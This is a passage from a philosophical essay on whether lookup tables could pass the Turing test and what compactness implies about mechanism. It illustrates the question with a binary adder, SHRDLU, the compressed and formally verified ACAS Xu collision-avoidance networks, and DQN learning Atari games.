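By the judge's sixth remark, the tree would need more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block used another of George Miller's estimates, 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, which is far higher than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn cite. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If the judge always picks one of these, the tree needs 10^15 replies to the first remark. At 100 bytes each, they would fill 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. But each further remark multiplies the number by 10^15, so the tree needs 10^30 second replies, 10^45 third replies and 10^90 sixth replies. Block allowed about a hundred sentences for an hour's test. If half of them are the judge's, the tree ends in 10^750 branches, while the version that lists whole conversations needs 10^1,500 strings.

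In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) counted the remarks a judge could type, including nonsensical ones. He limited each remark to 500 characters, drawn mostly from 10,000 common words, with a little room for invented words and punctuation. That still allows about 3.3 × 10^367 different remarks at every turn, and fifty turns produce a tree with more than 10^18,000 points. A machine needs only about 60,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes, to record which point a conversation has reached, because each additional bit doubles the number of points it can tell apart. Any modern computer could therefore keep track of its place in the tree, but it could not store a separate instruction for every point.

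Shieber, also a computer scientist, turned the calculation round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could support. A table needs at least one entry for each conversation, and *n* bits of conversation can take 2^*n* forms. If the universe can store *N* bits, and speech carries *b* bits per second, the longest possible test therefore lasts

*t* = log₂ *N* / *b* seconds.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) assumes that speech runs at 200 words a minute and carries five bits per word, or about 16.7 bits per second. It also assumes that the machine stores one bit in every cube with sides of one Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, and that the store fills a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light years, half the distance light could have travelled since the big bang. The store then holds *N* ≈ 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of *N*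 is about 610, and dividing that by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds of speech.

| Assumed store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| One bit per Planck volume, radius of 6.9 billion light years, instant signals | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, with ten times the radius | 37.2 seconds |
| One bit per Planck volume, with time for one signal to reach the edge and return | 26.9 seconds |
| Capacity limited by surface area, with the same allowance for signals | 18.0 seconds |
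| Radius of one mile, one terabit per cubic centimetre, instant signals | 5.6 seconds |

The third figure depends on the length of the conversation, not the size of the universe. A machine can't use an entry so far away that the signal would return after the conversation was over, so the largest useful store has a radius of 13.5 light-seconds, roughly ten times the distance to the moon. The fourth figure uses a result from quantum gravity that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. The last uses a storage density that Shieber considered reasonable.

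Even enormous changes in the size of the store have little effect on how long a conversation the machine can handle, because each additional bit of conversation doubles the table. Strictly, only the judge's words multiply the entries, so a conversation in which both sides talked equally might last about twice as long, but that would still be too short. Shieber concluded that a limit this short is incompatible with the notion of a Turing test.

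### What a judge can learn from outside

A judge can use these limits without opening the machine. Shieber showed how in a 2007 paper that borrowed the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering random challenges. Suppose Peter claims that two complicated networks of dots and lines are different, rather than the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria secretly picks one, shows him a copy with its dots shuffled at random, and asks which one she picked. If the networks are different and Peter is able to compare them, he can always tell. If they are the same, the copy matches both and he can only guess. He would guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Victoria can make the chance of error as small as she likes by asking more questions, although she never sees a proof in the usual sense.

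Shieber applied this reasoning to the capacity for conversation. Say that a machine has the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws *k* sequences at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is less than

e^(−*k*/16).

That probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A modest sample therefore supports a conclusion about conversations that never took place.

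A machine could memorise the sampled conversations with a record no longer than the sample, but to prepare for half of all conversations this way, it would need a table that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber generously estimated that the universe could store 10^200 bits, enough for a table of conversations up to about 670 characters, or 140 words. Even if that estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would be around 800 words. A machine that passes enough random tests longer than this must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

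The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on random sampling. Nobody knows how to draw a conversation at random from all the possible ones, and human judges don't try. They ask about the weather, the machine's childhood and its favourite film. A machine might handle most of what judges actually say and fail on most of what they could say. Shieber observed that judges can choose each test based on earlier answers, which in theory exposes a fraud much faster than random sampling. That helps if the judge is good at finding unusual questions, but the strength of the evidence then depends on the judge's skill, and the formula no longer measures that strength.

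Shieber granted that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing a test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claimed only to have answered Block's objection, and left open whether another objection might succeed.

### Possible in logic, impossible in practice

Block had expected the objection about size. He argued that a definition has to hold in every possible case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, however impractical. He also suggested that the machine might be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could record them. Shieber replied that the surface-area limit on information holds however finely matter divides.

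The appeal to logical possibility refutes the view that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave in certain ways, but not the weaker claim that, in our universe, such behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. Similarly, wind and rain could in principle carve a readable sentence into a cliff, but anyone who found one would have good reason to think someone had carved it.

Dennett wanted to repair the definition by making intelligence the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that averting such an explosion is the task of intelligence. Block answered that this sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it concedes his thesis. The condition is also hard to state. If the machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a table might qualify given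 plentiful storage. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our own methods may merely postpone it.

Block also doubted that a system is intelligent just because it is far smaller than a table of the same behaviour. He imagined a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It can keep this up for a decade as easily as for an hour, because it solves the same equations over and over. He thought it was arguably not intelligent, because even when it reproduces your philosophy, it does no philosophy itself and only computes trajectories. Shieber found this hard to distinguish from Searle's argument about the Chinese room, and reports that Block later said his own argument went too far.

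Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, used the table for the opposite purpose, to argue against people who say that no computer could ever pass the test. People often judge one another to be conscious within seconds, so he capped the conversation at a generous 10^20 bits. A table of all conversations up to that length is finite, and a computer can in principle compute any finite table. Anything that prevents computers from passing therefore can't be a limit on what is computable in principle, the kind of limit that the physicist Roger Penrose had claimed to find in Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

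The remaining issue is computing resources. Aaronson formulated the claim that Penrose would need, which is that any program that passes the test must use time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, making the table essentially the best possible program. If this were true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for the claim and little hope of proving it, because mathematicians can't yet prove even that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved efficiently.

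He mentions a variation suggested by the mathematician Gil Kalai, in which an efficient program may exist but finding it would take exponential resources. This worry is more relevant to a learned system, because training is a search for such a program. A network that learned to converse well over a wide enough range would show that the search is sometimes feasible, but not what kind of program the search had found.

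### Filling in the entries

McDermott objected that people call the table trivial because they think about its search mechanism and ignore its entries. For example, each entry needs a schedule for its keystrokes as well as a sentence, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and the judge would notice if the machine did not.

The programmers can't save much space with tricks either. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat it. A true table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A program could store the name in a single memory location and use the same branch for all of them, but it would then have an internal state that stands for the judge's name and contributes to many conversations, so it would no longer be a table. Block had suggested that a few trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's might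 do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. McDermott replied that nobody has produced a plausible list of such tricks, and that a serious attempt to shrink the table would turn into ordinary research on artificial intelligence.

He then asked where the entries could come from. If an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, that would be cheating. Suppose instead that a crowd of actors records a reply to every possible next remark, and the machine plays back the one that matches what the judge says. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a delay. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole tree of replies before the judge arrived. McDermott found no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualified any table made this way. But Block thought his machine differed from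 a two-way radio because nothing the judge says reaches the programmers.

McDermott proposed another origin for the table, starting with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and has beliefs if she does. Compilers, which translate and rearrange programs, may "unroll" a loop by writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the test lasts only an hour, a compiler with unlimited space could unroll the entire model into Block's table, a vast tree of if-then statements with one path for each possible conversation. Every step preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott saw no plausible step at which it would lose its beliefs, so he concluded that the table would have whatever beliefs the model had.

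But, as with the enriched thermostat, a gradual series doesn't show that its two ends are alike. Also, to put a finished reply in each entry, the compiler has to go through the model's reasoning for every possible conversation. If recording actors in advance makes the table a playback device, running a thinking program in advance should too. McDermott's argument works better as a warning against judging the table by picturing a clerk who looks things up. Unlike a toaster, the table would contain an immense amount of information about how Aunt Bertha thinks.

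Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in saying that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Such a fault might appear in the machine's contact with its surroundings. It can't discuss this morning's news or a bang in the next room unless its programmers happened to foresee them. Block replied to a similar objection that ignorance of current events isn't a lack of intelligence, since the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. He also argued that one could extend the table to a robot by storing a movement for every possible sequence of sights and sounds. This would remove the fault but require a far larger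 table. A critic who still called the robot unintelligent would have to look inside it for the reason, as Block did.

### The table of a language model

The lookup table has recently reappeared in a dispute about whether language models are conscious. Consciousness is different from belief, understanding or agency, but the dispute depends partly on whether the size of the table matters.

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) says that scientists test a theory of consciousness by using it to predict a system's experience from its inner workings, then comparing the prediction with what the system says and does. He then imagines replacing the system with a lookup table that behaves identically. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the behaviour, and Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction never changes under any such replacement, it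 depends on behaviour alone, so no test could refute the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial. He argues that language models are so close to lookup tables and similar substitutes that no testable, non-trivial theory could imply that they are conscious.

He makes the same argument using the shortest possible program for a given function instead of the table. An astronomically large mechanism and a very small one can therefore implement the same function, so counting the function's inputs and outputs doesn't tell us which kind of mechanism a system has.

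Julian D'Costa, in the blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, replied that a table has behaviour only if someone can build it. Small examples make this easy to forget. An engineer can make a chip for single-digit multiplication by storing the 100 answers, or by building a circuit that adds and shifts digits. Both fit in a pocket calculator, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes. It has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and reads up to 2,048 at a time, so D'Costa calculated that a table covering every possible input would take 1.8 × 10^9,641 bytes. Because that table is too large to build, anyone who observes behaviour like Pythia's can infer that its source has a non-trivial internal structure.

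A comment under the post, evidently by Hoel, replies that a substitute need not be buildable. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, the resources needed to build it would be no defence of the theory. The comment adds that the table is only the last in a chain of substitutes, and that the argument could use others.

Hoel asks what a theory should say about a possible system. The resources it would need are irrelevant to that question, as they were to Block's attack on a definition. D'Costa's argument is stronger as a claim about what we can learn from a system that exists. But the title of his post claims too much, because we can infer from the storage figures that the system has some structure, but not whether that structure is conscious.

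### From compactness to mechanism

Size alone doesn't make a system intelligent, even if McDermott is right about Aunt Bertha's table, because the table would get its beliefs from the program it came from. As he pointed out, almost all other tables of the same size would type gibberish.

If storage is limited, though, success over a large input space is evidence about how a machine works. Suppose a machine fills its 40 gigabytes of memory with 400 million replies of 100 bytes each. If the judge chooses an opening remark at random from Block's 10^15, the chance that the machine has stored a reply to it is 1 in 2.5 million. A few good answers to such remarks would show that a machine with this much memory uses the same parts to handle many different inputs, and doesn't have the separate arrangement for each occasion that Descartes thought every machine would need. Premise 2 is therefore easier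 to defend as a claim about machines that could exist than as a claim about all conceivable ones.

Even in that form, the argument doesn't favour learned systems over hand-coded ones, since an engineer could write a compact program by hand. It also leaves open whether the shared parts are a grammar, a simulation of particles, a model of the world or something else. ELIZA is compact too, with two hundred lines that produce a reply to anything, but it fails because so many of its replies are poor. The evidence for a richer mechanism comes from a compact machine that also replies aptly, over a range too large for it to have stored.

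That range is often smaller than it looks. If most people ask the same few thousand questions, a small table can answer most of them, and its success is not evidence of a general mechanism. Experiments have to determine how much of their training text language models memorise. The most informative questions are ones whose answers nobody could have stored in advance. There are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a 40-gigabyte machine that reliably multiplies randomly chosen pairs must be calculating most of the answers.

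## An adder, a blocks-world program and a collision-avoidance table

Calculating answers instead of looking them up can take very little hardware. Most modern processors contain a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers (a bit is a 0 or a 1). Each number can take 2^64 values, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The circuit adds every pair correctly, but checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, and a table of the answers would fill nearly 3 × 10^39 bytes. Yet an engineer can design the circuit by hand from a few hundred logic gates, each of which combines two bits by a fixed rule.

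### Carrying the one

The circuit adds as children do on paper, column by column from the right. In column *i* it takes one bit from each number, *a*_i and *b*_i, and a carry, *c*_i, from the column before. It then produces a digit of the sum and a carry for the next column:

*s*_i = *a*_i ⊕ *b*_i ⊕ *c*_i

*c*_(i+1) = (*a*_i AND *b*_i) OR (*c*_i AND (*a*_i ⊕ *b*_i))

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", so the digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The carry is 1 when at least two of them are. Adding 6 (0110) and 3 (0011) gives 1 with no carry in the rightmost column, 0 with a carry of 1 in each of the next two, and 1 in the last. The result is 1001, or 9. Each column needs five gates, so 64 columns need 320. Fast processors use extra gates to work out several carries at once, but they compute the same function.

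The circuit can be this small because everything to the right of a column affects it through a single bit, the carry. The first 63 columns can hold any of 2^126 combinations, but they affect the last column only by whether they produce a carry. This also lets an engineer prove the circuit correct without testing it. If every column is correct whenever its incoming carry is correct, and the first column starts with a carry of 0, then every sum is correct.

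Changing any one of the adder's input bits changes the sum, so its effective input space is enormous, unlike that of the program that always prints "yes". We can correctly infer from the adder's compactness that it has a mechanism, but that mechanism only adds bits and carries. Since hardly anyone thinks an adder believes or understands anything, a vast input space isn't enough for belief or understanding, even when a compact mechanism handles it.

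Generativity doesn't make a system different in kind either. An engineer can build a circuit that adds one column of digits, feed it the digits one pair at a time and store the carry in one bit of memory. This serial adder handles numbers of any length. It is also systematic in a small way, since if it can add 5 to 3 it can add 3 to 5. But nothing in it is about anything in particular. The same circuit will add sheep, seconds or pounds, much as Dennett's control box would regulate a room or a water tank.

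### Picking up a big red block

It is clearer what the states of SHRDLU were about. The computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote this program at MIT between 1968 and 1970 and published it in full in 1972. A person typed English sentences, and the program replied in English and moved coloured blocks and pyramids with a robot arm. It had a hand-written grammar, a dictionary and an explicit model of the scene. *Winograd's SHRDLU* also describes a collection of rules about how blocks behave and a deductive system called PLANNER, which drew conclusions from those rules.

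In the best-known conversation, the user begins by typing "Pick up a big red block." The program first analyzes the grammar. *Computers are pretty dumb, but they're dumb fast* reproduces this analysis, which labels the sentence a command with the verb "pick", the particle "up" and, as its object, a noun group made of an article, two adjectives and a noun. The program then turns the noun group into a search of its model for a big red block. It finds one with a green block on top. The rules about blocks allow the arm to lift only an object with a clear top, so PLANNER creates a smaller task, clearing the red block. The program finds a free space, moves the green block there, lifts the red one and types "OK".

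The grammar is recursive, so the sentences it covers have no maximum length. The user later asks, "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" The program correctly names the green pyramid. It also keeps a record of its actions and the goals behind them. When the user asks why it picked up the green pyramid, it replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, and further "why" questions lead back to the answer "Because you asked me to." *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) calls this record part of "a simple model of its own mentality".

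SHRDLU therefore had generativity and a model of its world, but Winograd wrote both by hand rather than training the program on examples. It could take in new information during a conversation, but only in forms he had provided for, and its grammar never changed. For example, a user can define the unfamiliar word "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then builds one.

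In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) proposed everyday tests of understanding, such as whether a listener carries out a request or later acts on a fact you supplied. SHRDLU passes these tests within its blocks world, but ELIZA fails them, although its replies can look just as good. Winograd pointed out that if you type "I am therefore I think", ELIZA asks how long you have been therefore you think. He warned that a good reply may come from "a special purpose trick", so the quality of replies is a poor measure of understanding.

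Searle named SHRDLU as a program his Chinese room argument was meant to cover, and would have denied that it understood anything. Readers who judge by internal organisation have more reason to credit it with a little understanding. SHRDLU uses the same model to locate the green pyramid, interpret "it", plan a movement and answer a question about the past, so one state has many uses, as in Dennett's enriched thermostat. Someone who thinks a trained network understands because it combines reusable parts and models its subject should say the same about SHRDLU, or name something further that SHRDLU lacked.

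### Beyond the tabletop

SHRDLU impressed many people, who expected similar programs to handle wider subjects soon. Winograd soon stopped work on it and started again on different principles. In a 1991 interview, he said he had worked through the famous conversation line by line. He said the program would probably answer questions similar to those in the conversation, but he had never tried to make it usable by strangers. Its grammar allowed an unlimited number of sentences, but the program as a whole could handle far fewer.

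The deeper difficulty was knowledge of the world. In his lectures, Winograd compares two sentences with the same form, "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river". Only someone who knows that rivers don't buy things can tell that the river is a place. About fifty words describe everything on a tabletop of toy blocks, so a programmer can supply all the facts that sentences about it depend on, but a kitchen would require vastly more.

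A program also has to combine facts. SIR, an earlier program that Winograd described, could conclude that a nostril is part of a professor from the facts that a nostril is part of a nose, a nose is part of a person, and a professor is a kind of person. But it had no general way to combine relations such as "part of" and "owns", so its author wrote special code for the combinations. That is manageable with a few relations, but 1,000 relations form about half a million pairs.

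Cyc was the largest attempt to overcome this by hand. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write down the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader has it, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. His staff wrote it as statements in a logical language from which a program could draw conclusions. In 1995 Lenat reported that about a hundred person-years of work had produced some 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. By 2017, more than a thousand person-years of work had produced about 24.5 million rules and assertions.

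Cyc therefore shows that hand-coding can go far beyond a tabletop. But its designers couldn't keep so many statements consistent in a single collection, so they divided them into contexts, where vampires could exist in a novel without existing in a hospital. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to acquire most further knowledge by reading, but three decades later people had still written most of its rules. This is a practical reason to let a training procedure build a system's organisation. The reason would be just as good if trained systems understood nothing, and it leaves open that someone might find better ways to hand-code general understanding.

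### Two gigabytes of advice

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn, shows what happens when learning replaces a table and the task stays the same. Its seven inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Its five outputs are "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

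*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table covering 120 million combinations of inputs. The table stores a score for each of five advisories at every combination, for a total of 600 million numbers, and takes up more than 2 gigabytes. The system finds the stored combination nearest to the current situation and chooses the advisory with the best score.

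The designers specified how aircraft move, how uncertain their movements are, and how bad a collision or a needless alert would be. A computer then calculated the table's entries using dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of each action from the values of the situations it may lead to. So the table is neither strictly hand-coded nor learned from examples. Since nobody wrote this table's input-output rule, the lack of a hand-written rule doesn't make a system special.

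The table takes up two gigabytes, too much for the older computers that aviation authorities have certified. In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed approximating it with a neural network. The 2018 version had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days, and the network gave a different advisory from the table in 2 per cent of the stored situations.

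In many situations the best two advisories have almost equal scores, so a tiny numerical error can change the advice. When trained with the usual measure of error, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94 per cent by penalising the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or the others too high.

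The single network took fifty times as long as the table to give advice, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller ones, each for a particular combination of previous advice and time until loss of vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.451 per 10,000 encounters against 1.472), but they reversed the direction of a turn more often (in 3.1 per cent of encounters against 2.7). The researchers attributed the lower collision rate to interpolation. The table jumps from one stored situation to the next, while a network's scores change smoothly in between.

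Such a table can also be shrunk without machine learning. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) used binary decision diagrams, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Branches that would continue identically are merged, and there are many of these because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice. This reduced five tables of 944 megabytes each to programs of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes that give exactly the same advisories. Unlike the networks, the diagrams don't keep the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once.

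| Version | Storage | Advisories that differ from the source table |
|---|---|---|
| Original score table | Over 2 GB | None |
| Decision trees fitted by Julian and colleagues | Up to 100 MB | Over 6% |
| Their single neural network | 2.4 MB | 2% |
| Decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues, from a larger set of tables | 11.9 MB for all five | None |

### Proving things about the networks

An engineer can prove an adder correct by reading its carry rule, but a trained network has no such rule to read, and testing it on the table's entries doesn't cover the situations between them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method for proving properties across all of these situations at once, and tried it on an early set of the 45 networks, which took up less than 3 megabytes.

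Each network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If we knew which units were passing on 0, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But there are 2^300 possible combinations of units that pass on 0 and units that don't, far too many to check. The method starts with the equations and a property the network should have, then searches for an input that violates the property. It considers the two possibilities for a unit separately only when it has to. If it finds such an input, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the specified range.

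Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. They also tried to prove that, in all 45 networks, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. They succeeded for 41 and ran out of time on the other four. One network failed a consistency test. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", it should have advised either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", but the method found an input for which it advised something else. The table did not have this error. The program that produced the proofs used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues could not completely rule out an error from rounding.

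None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other, which depends on how they move over many successive pieces of advice. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that they would. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to find one by working backwards from collisions to see whether any permitted starting position led to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying straight at a constant speed. Within about a minute they found starting positions from which the networks steered the aircraft to within 500 feet of the intruder.

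In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the input scale, and Bak and Tran considered this jump a likely cause of the collision. They did prove that a version of the system that rounded its inputs was safe in a narrower case, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

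Good average performance can hide failures of this sort, because most situations need no action. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with their tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99 per cent of the situations where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70 per cent of those where it was to turn. These tables have more entries than the one described in 2018, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between tables rather than from compression.

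### The same pilot's adviser

If replacing the table with networks changed the system's status, it most plausibly did so by making the system an agent, since the system steers towards an outcome. "It keeps aircraft apart" is a short and useful description, but it fits the table just as well as the networks. Both versions would also fail the test in *Discovering Agents*, because they would keep giving the same advice if someone crossed the controls so that advice to turn left sent the aircraft right.

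The networks have no advantage under Butlin's criterion either. Their training was supervised, with the table supplying the correct score for every example. Only the dynamic programming evaluated each manoeuvre by its consequences, and it had finished before training began. Using such a process to produce a table doesn't make the table, or a network that copies it, an agent.

A defender of premise 2 could say that we should look at internal organisation instead. A network reuses the same weights across millions of situations, and it might have learned to represent something useful, such as how close the aircraft will come if both fly straight on. We could test this reasonable hypothesis by examining the network's internal states. But there is some evidence that the networks did not represent this distance precisely. The original table included a penalty that applied only when the aircraft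 were on course to pass within 4,000 feet. The networks reproduced it badly because it started and stopped abruptly, and network outputs tend to change smoothly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data, calculated the closest distance with trigonometry and added the penalty back afterwards.

The decision diagrams also reuse parts, and they reproduce the advisories more faithfully than the networks do. It would be strange to say that the table gained beliefs when it was compressed into networks but not when it was compressed into diagrams, unless we could point to something in the networks that deserved to be called a belief. Researchers have similarly turned some game-playing networks into decision trees, so a policy can be stored in a very different form and still produce much the same behaviour. In ACAS Xu, learning saved memory, smoothed the advice and introduced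 new errors. None of this gives us a reason to ascribe agency or belief to the networks that we didn't already have for the table.

### Open-ended input from the world

Someone who still thinks scale matters can reply that these are the wrong examples, because the claim was about systems that receive open-ended input from the world, and none of the three does. Input is open-ended if nobody can list in advance the features that will matter. It comes from the world if the things it is about both help cause it and can be affected by the system's outputs.

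The adder accepts a vast number of inputs, but its designer knows exactly what matters about every pair of numbers. SHRDLU accepts an unlimited range of sentences about a world whose contents its author chose. *SHRDLU the Robot* explains that a computer simulated both the arm and the tabletop, and that the user typed everything at a keyboard. ACAS Xu is connected to the real world, because its readings come from sensors and its advice changes where the aircraft goes, but its designers had already reduced that world to seven quantities. A flock of geese makes no difference to its advice unless the flock changes one of those quantities.

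This reply is good and not ad hoc. It explains why an eye and an ear did more for Dennett's thermostat than extra temperature readings would have. It also explains why the adder seems such an unpromising candidate for a mind, even though it has about 10^30 times as many possible inputs as ACAS Xu has stored situations.

But a defender who gives this reply has to abandon much of the original argument, conceding that the number of inputs doesn't matter in itself and that compactness, generativity and learning are each insufficient. The reply also makes learning look like a means to an end. If a thousand more years of work on something like Cyc produced a hand-written system that coped with open-ended input from the world, the reply would give us no reason to rank it below a trained one. To rank it lower, the defender would need a separate argument that a system's history matters, such as Dretske's.

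The reply also sets a standard that some learned systems may not meet. A program that learns from the screen of a video game affects its next input, but the game's world is as artificial as SHRDLU's tabletop. A language model trained only on text receives enormously varied input about the real world, though all of it comes through other people's words. Defenders of the reply have to say whether such indirect contact is enough, and the amount of text doesn't settle that question.

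## A network that learned Atari games from pixels

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is the best-known program to have learned video games from the screen and the score. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes how it learned 49 Atari 2600 games. DQN's moves change the screens it receives next, which makes it a candidate for agency. It may also have internal states that represent something, which a system needs in order to have beliefs.

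### From four frames to a joystick move

The console draws a colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels sixty times a second. DQN takes every fourth picture, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels. Its input is the four most recent of these, because a single picture can't show which way a ball is moving. The network passes them through three layers of filters, which respond to the same small patterns anywhere in the image, and then through a layer of 512 units. It has about 1.7 million weights and one output for each move available, from 4 to 18 depending on the game.

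Each output, called a Q-value, estimates how many points the player will score by making a particular move and playing well afterwards. Points count for 1 per cent less with every step of delay. DQN usually makes the move with the highest Q-value. At the start of training all its moves were random, and later a tenth of them were, so that it kept trying alternatives.

Nobody gives the network the correct Q-values. Suppose it makes move *a* in situation *s*, receives a reward *r* (the change in the score, cut down to 1, 0 or −1) and arrives in situation *s*′. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

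[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]²

where γ is 0.99 and "max" picks out the Q-value of the best next move. If a move leads somewhere more promising than the network had estimated, its Q-value rises, even if the move scored nothing itself. Over many repetitions, credit passes back from the points to the earlier moves that made them possible.

This procedure is often unstable in large networks, partly because successive screens are alike and partly because every adjustment to the network also shifts the target. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million steps, trained the network on random samples of them, and calculated the targets with an older copy of the network. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely without the stored steps.

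After about 38 days' worth of play on each game, DQN beat the best earlier learning programs in 43 of 49 games. In 29 games it scored more than 75 per cent as high as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours, with random play counted as zero. It did best, relative to the tester, at Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball could destroy the bricks from behind. Its worst results were in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that games requiring longer-range plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a major challenge.

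Mnih and colleagues used the same DQN method for every game but trained a separate network for each. As Butlin notes, a network loses its ability to play one game when it is trained on another.

### A large format and a small console

DQN's input is four images of 84 × 84 pixels, which contain 28,224 grey values in total. Each value can take 256 levels, so there are nominally 256^28,224 possible inputs, or about 10^67,970. Nearly all of them look like television static and never occur in a game.

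The console's memory sets a much lower limit. It holds 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits, so it has 2^1,024 possible states, about 10^308. According to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, the memory's contents and the joystick inputs determine the console's next state. So in any one game, the number of different inputs that can reach DQN isn't much greater than 10^308. The joystick moves between the four pictures add only a few digits to that figure.

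This is still far more than DQN could store. Its weights take up about 7 megabytes, and it trained on 50 million steps. We can infer that the network found some general way of handling the game, as we might for a machine that converses, only if it was tested on a broad sample of situations. A game may put the player through much the same few situations every time.

The variety on the screen also comes from a very small program. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) gives a maximum size of 4 kilobytes for a game's program. The network that learns to play is more than a thousand times larger than the program that generates everything it receives.

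### Properties that no sensor detects

Jerry Fodor's *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) makes the best case for thinking that raw input matters. Fodor argued that creatures that represent the world, unlike single-celled organisms that merely react to it, can respond selectively to properties that figure in no law of nature. A thermostat's metal strip bends according to a law about temperature, but there is no law about being a crumpled shirt. Crumpled shirts reflect light in endlessly different ways, so no sensor can detect them by a simple law. A creature that recognizes them has to infer what is there from the properties its sensors do detect, and Fodor thought it needed representations to do so.

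On this view, the number of possible inputs matters indirectly. A property such as "the ball is about to get behind the wall" corresponds to a vast collection of pixel patterns that may not share the same brightness at any point. A system that receives 28,224 grey values therefore has to do a great deal of processing before it can respond to the ball, while a system that receives one temperature reading needs no such processing.

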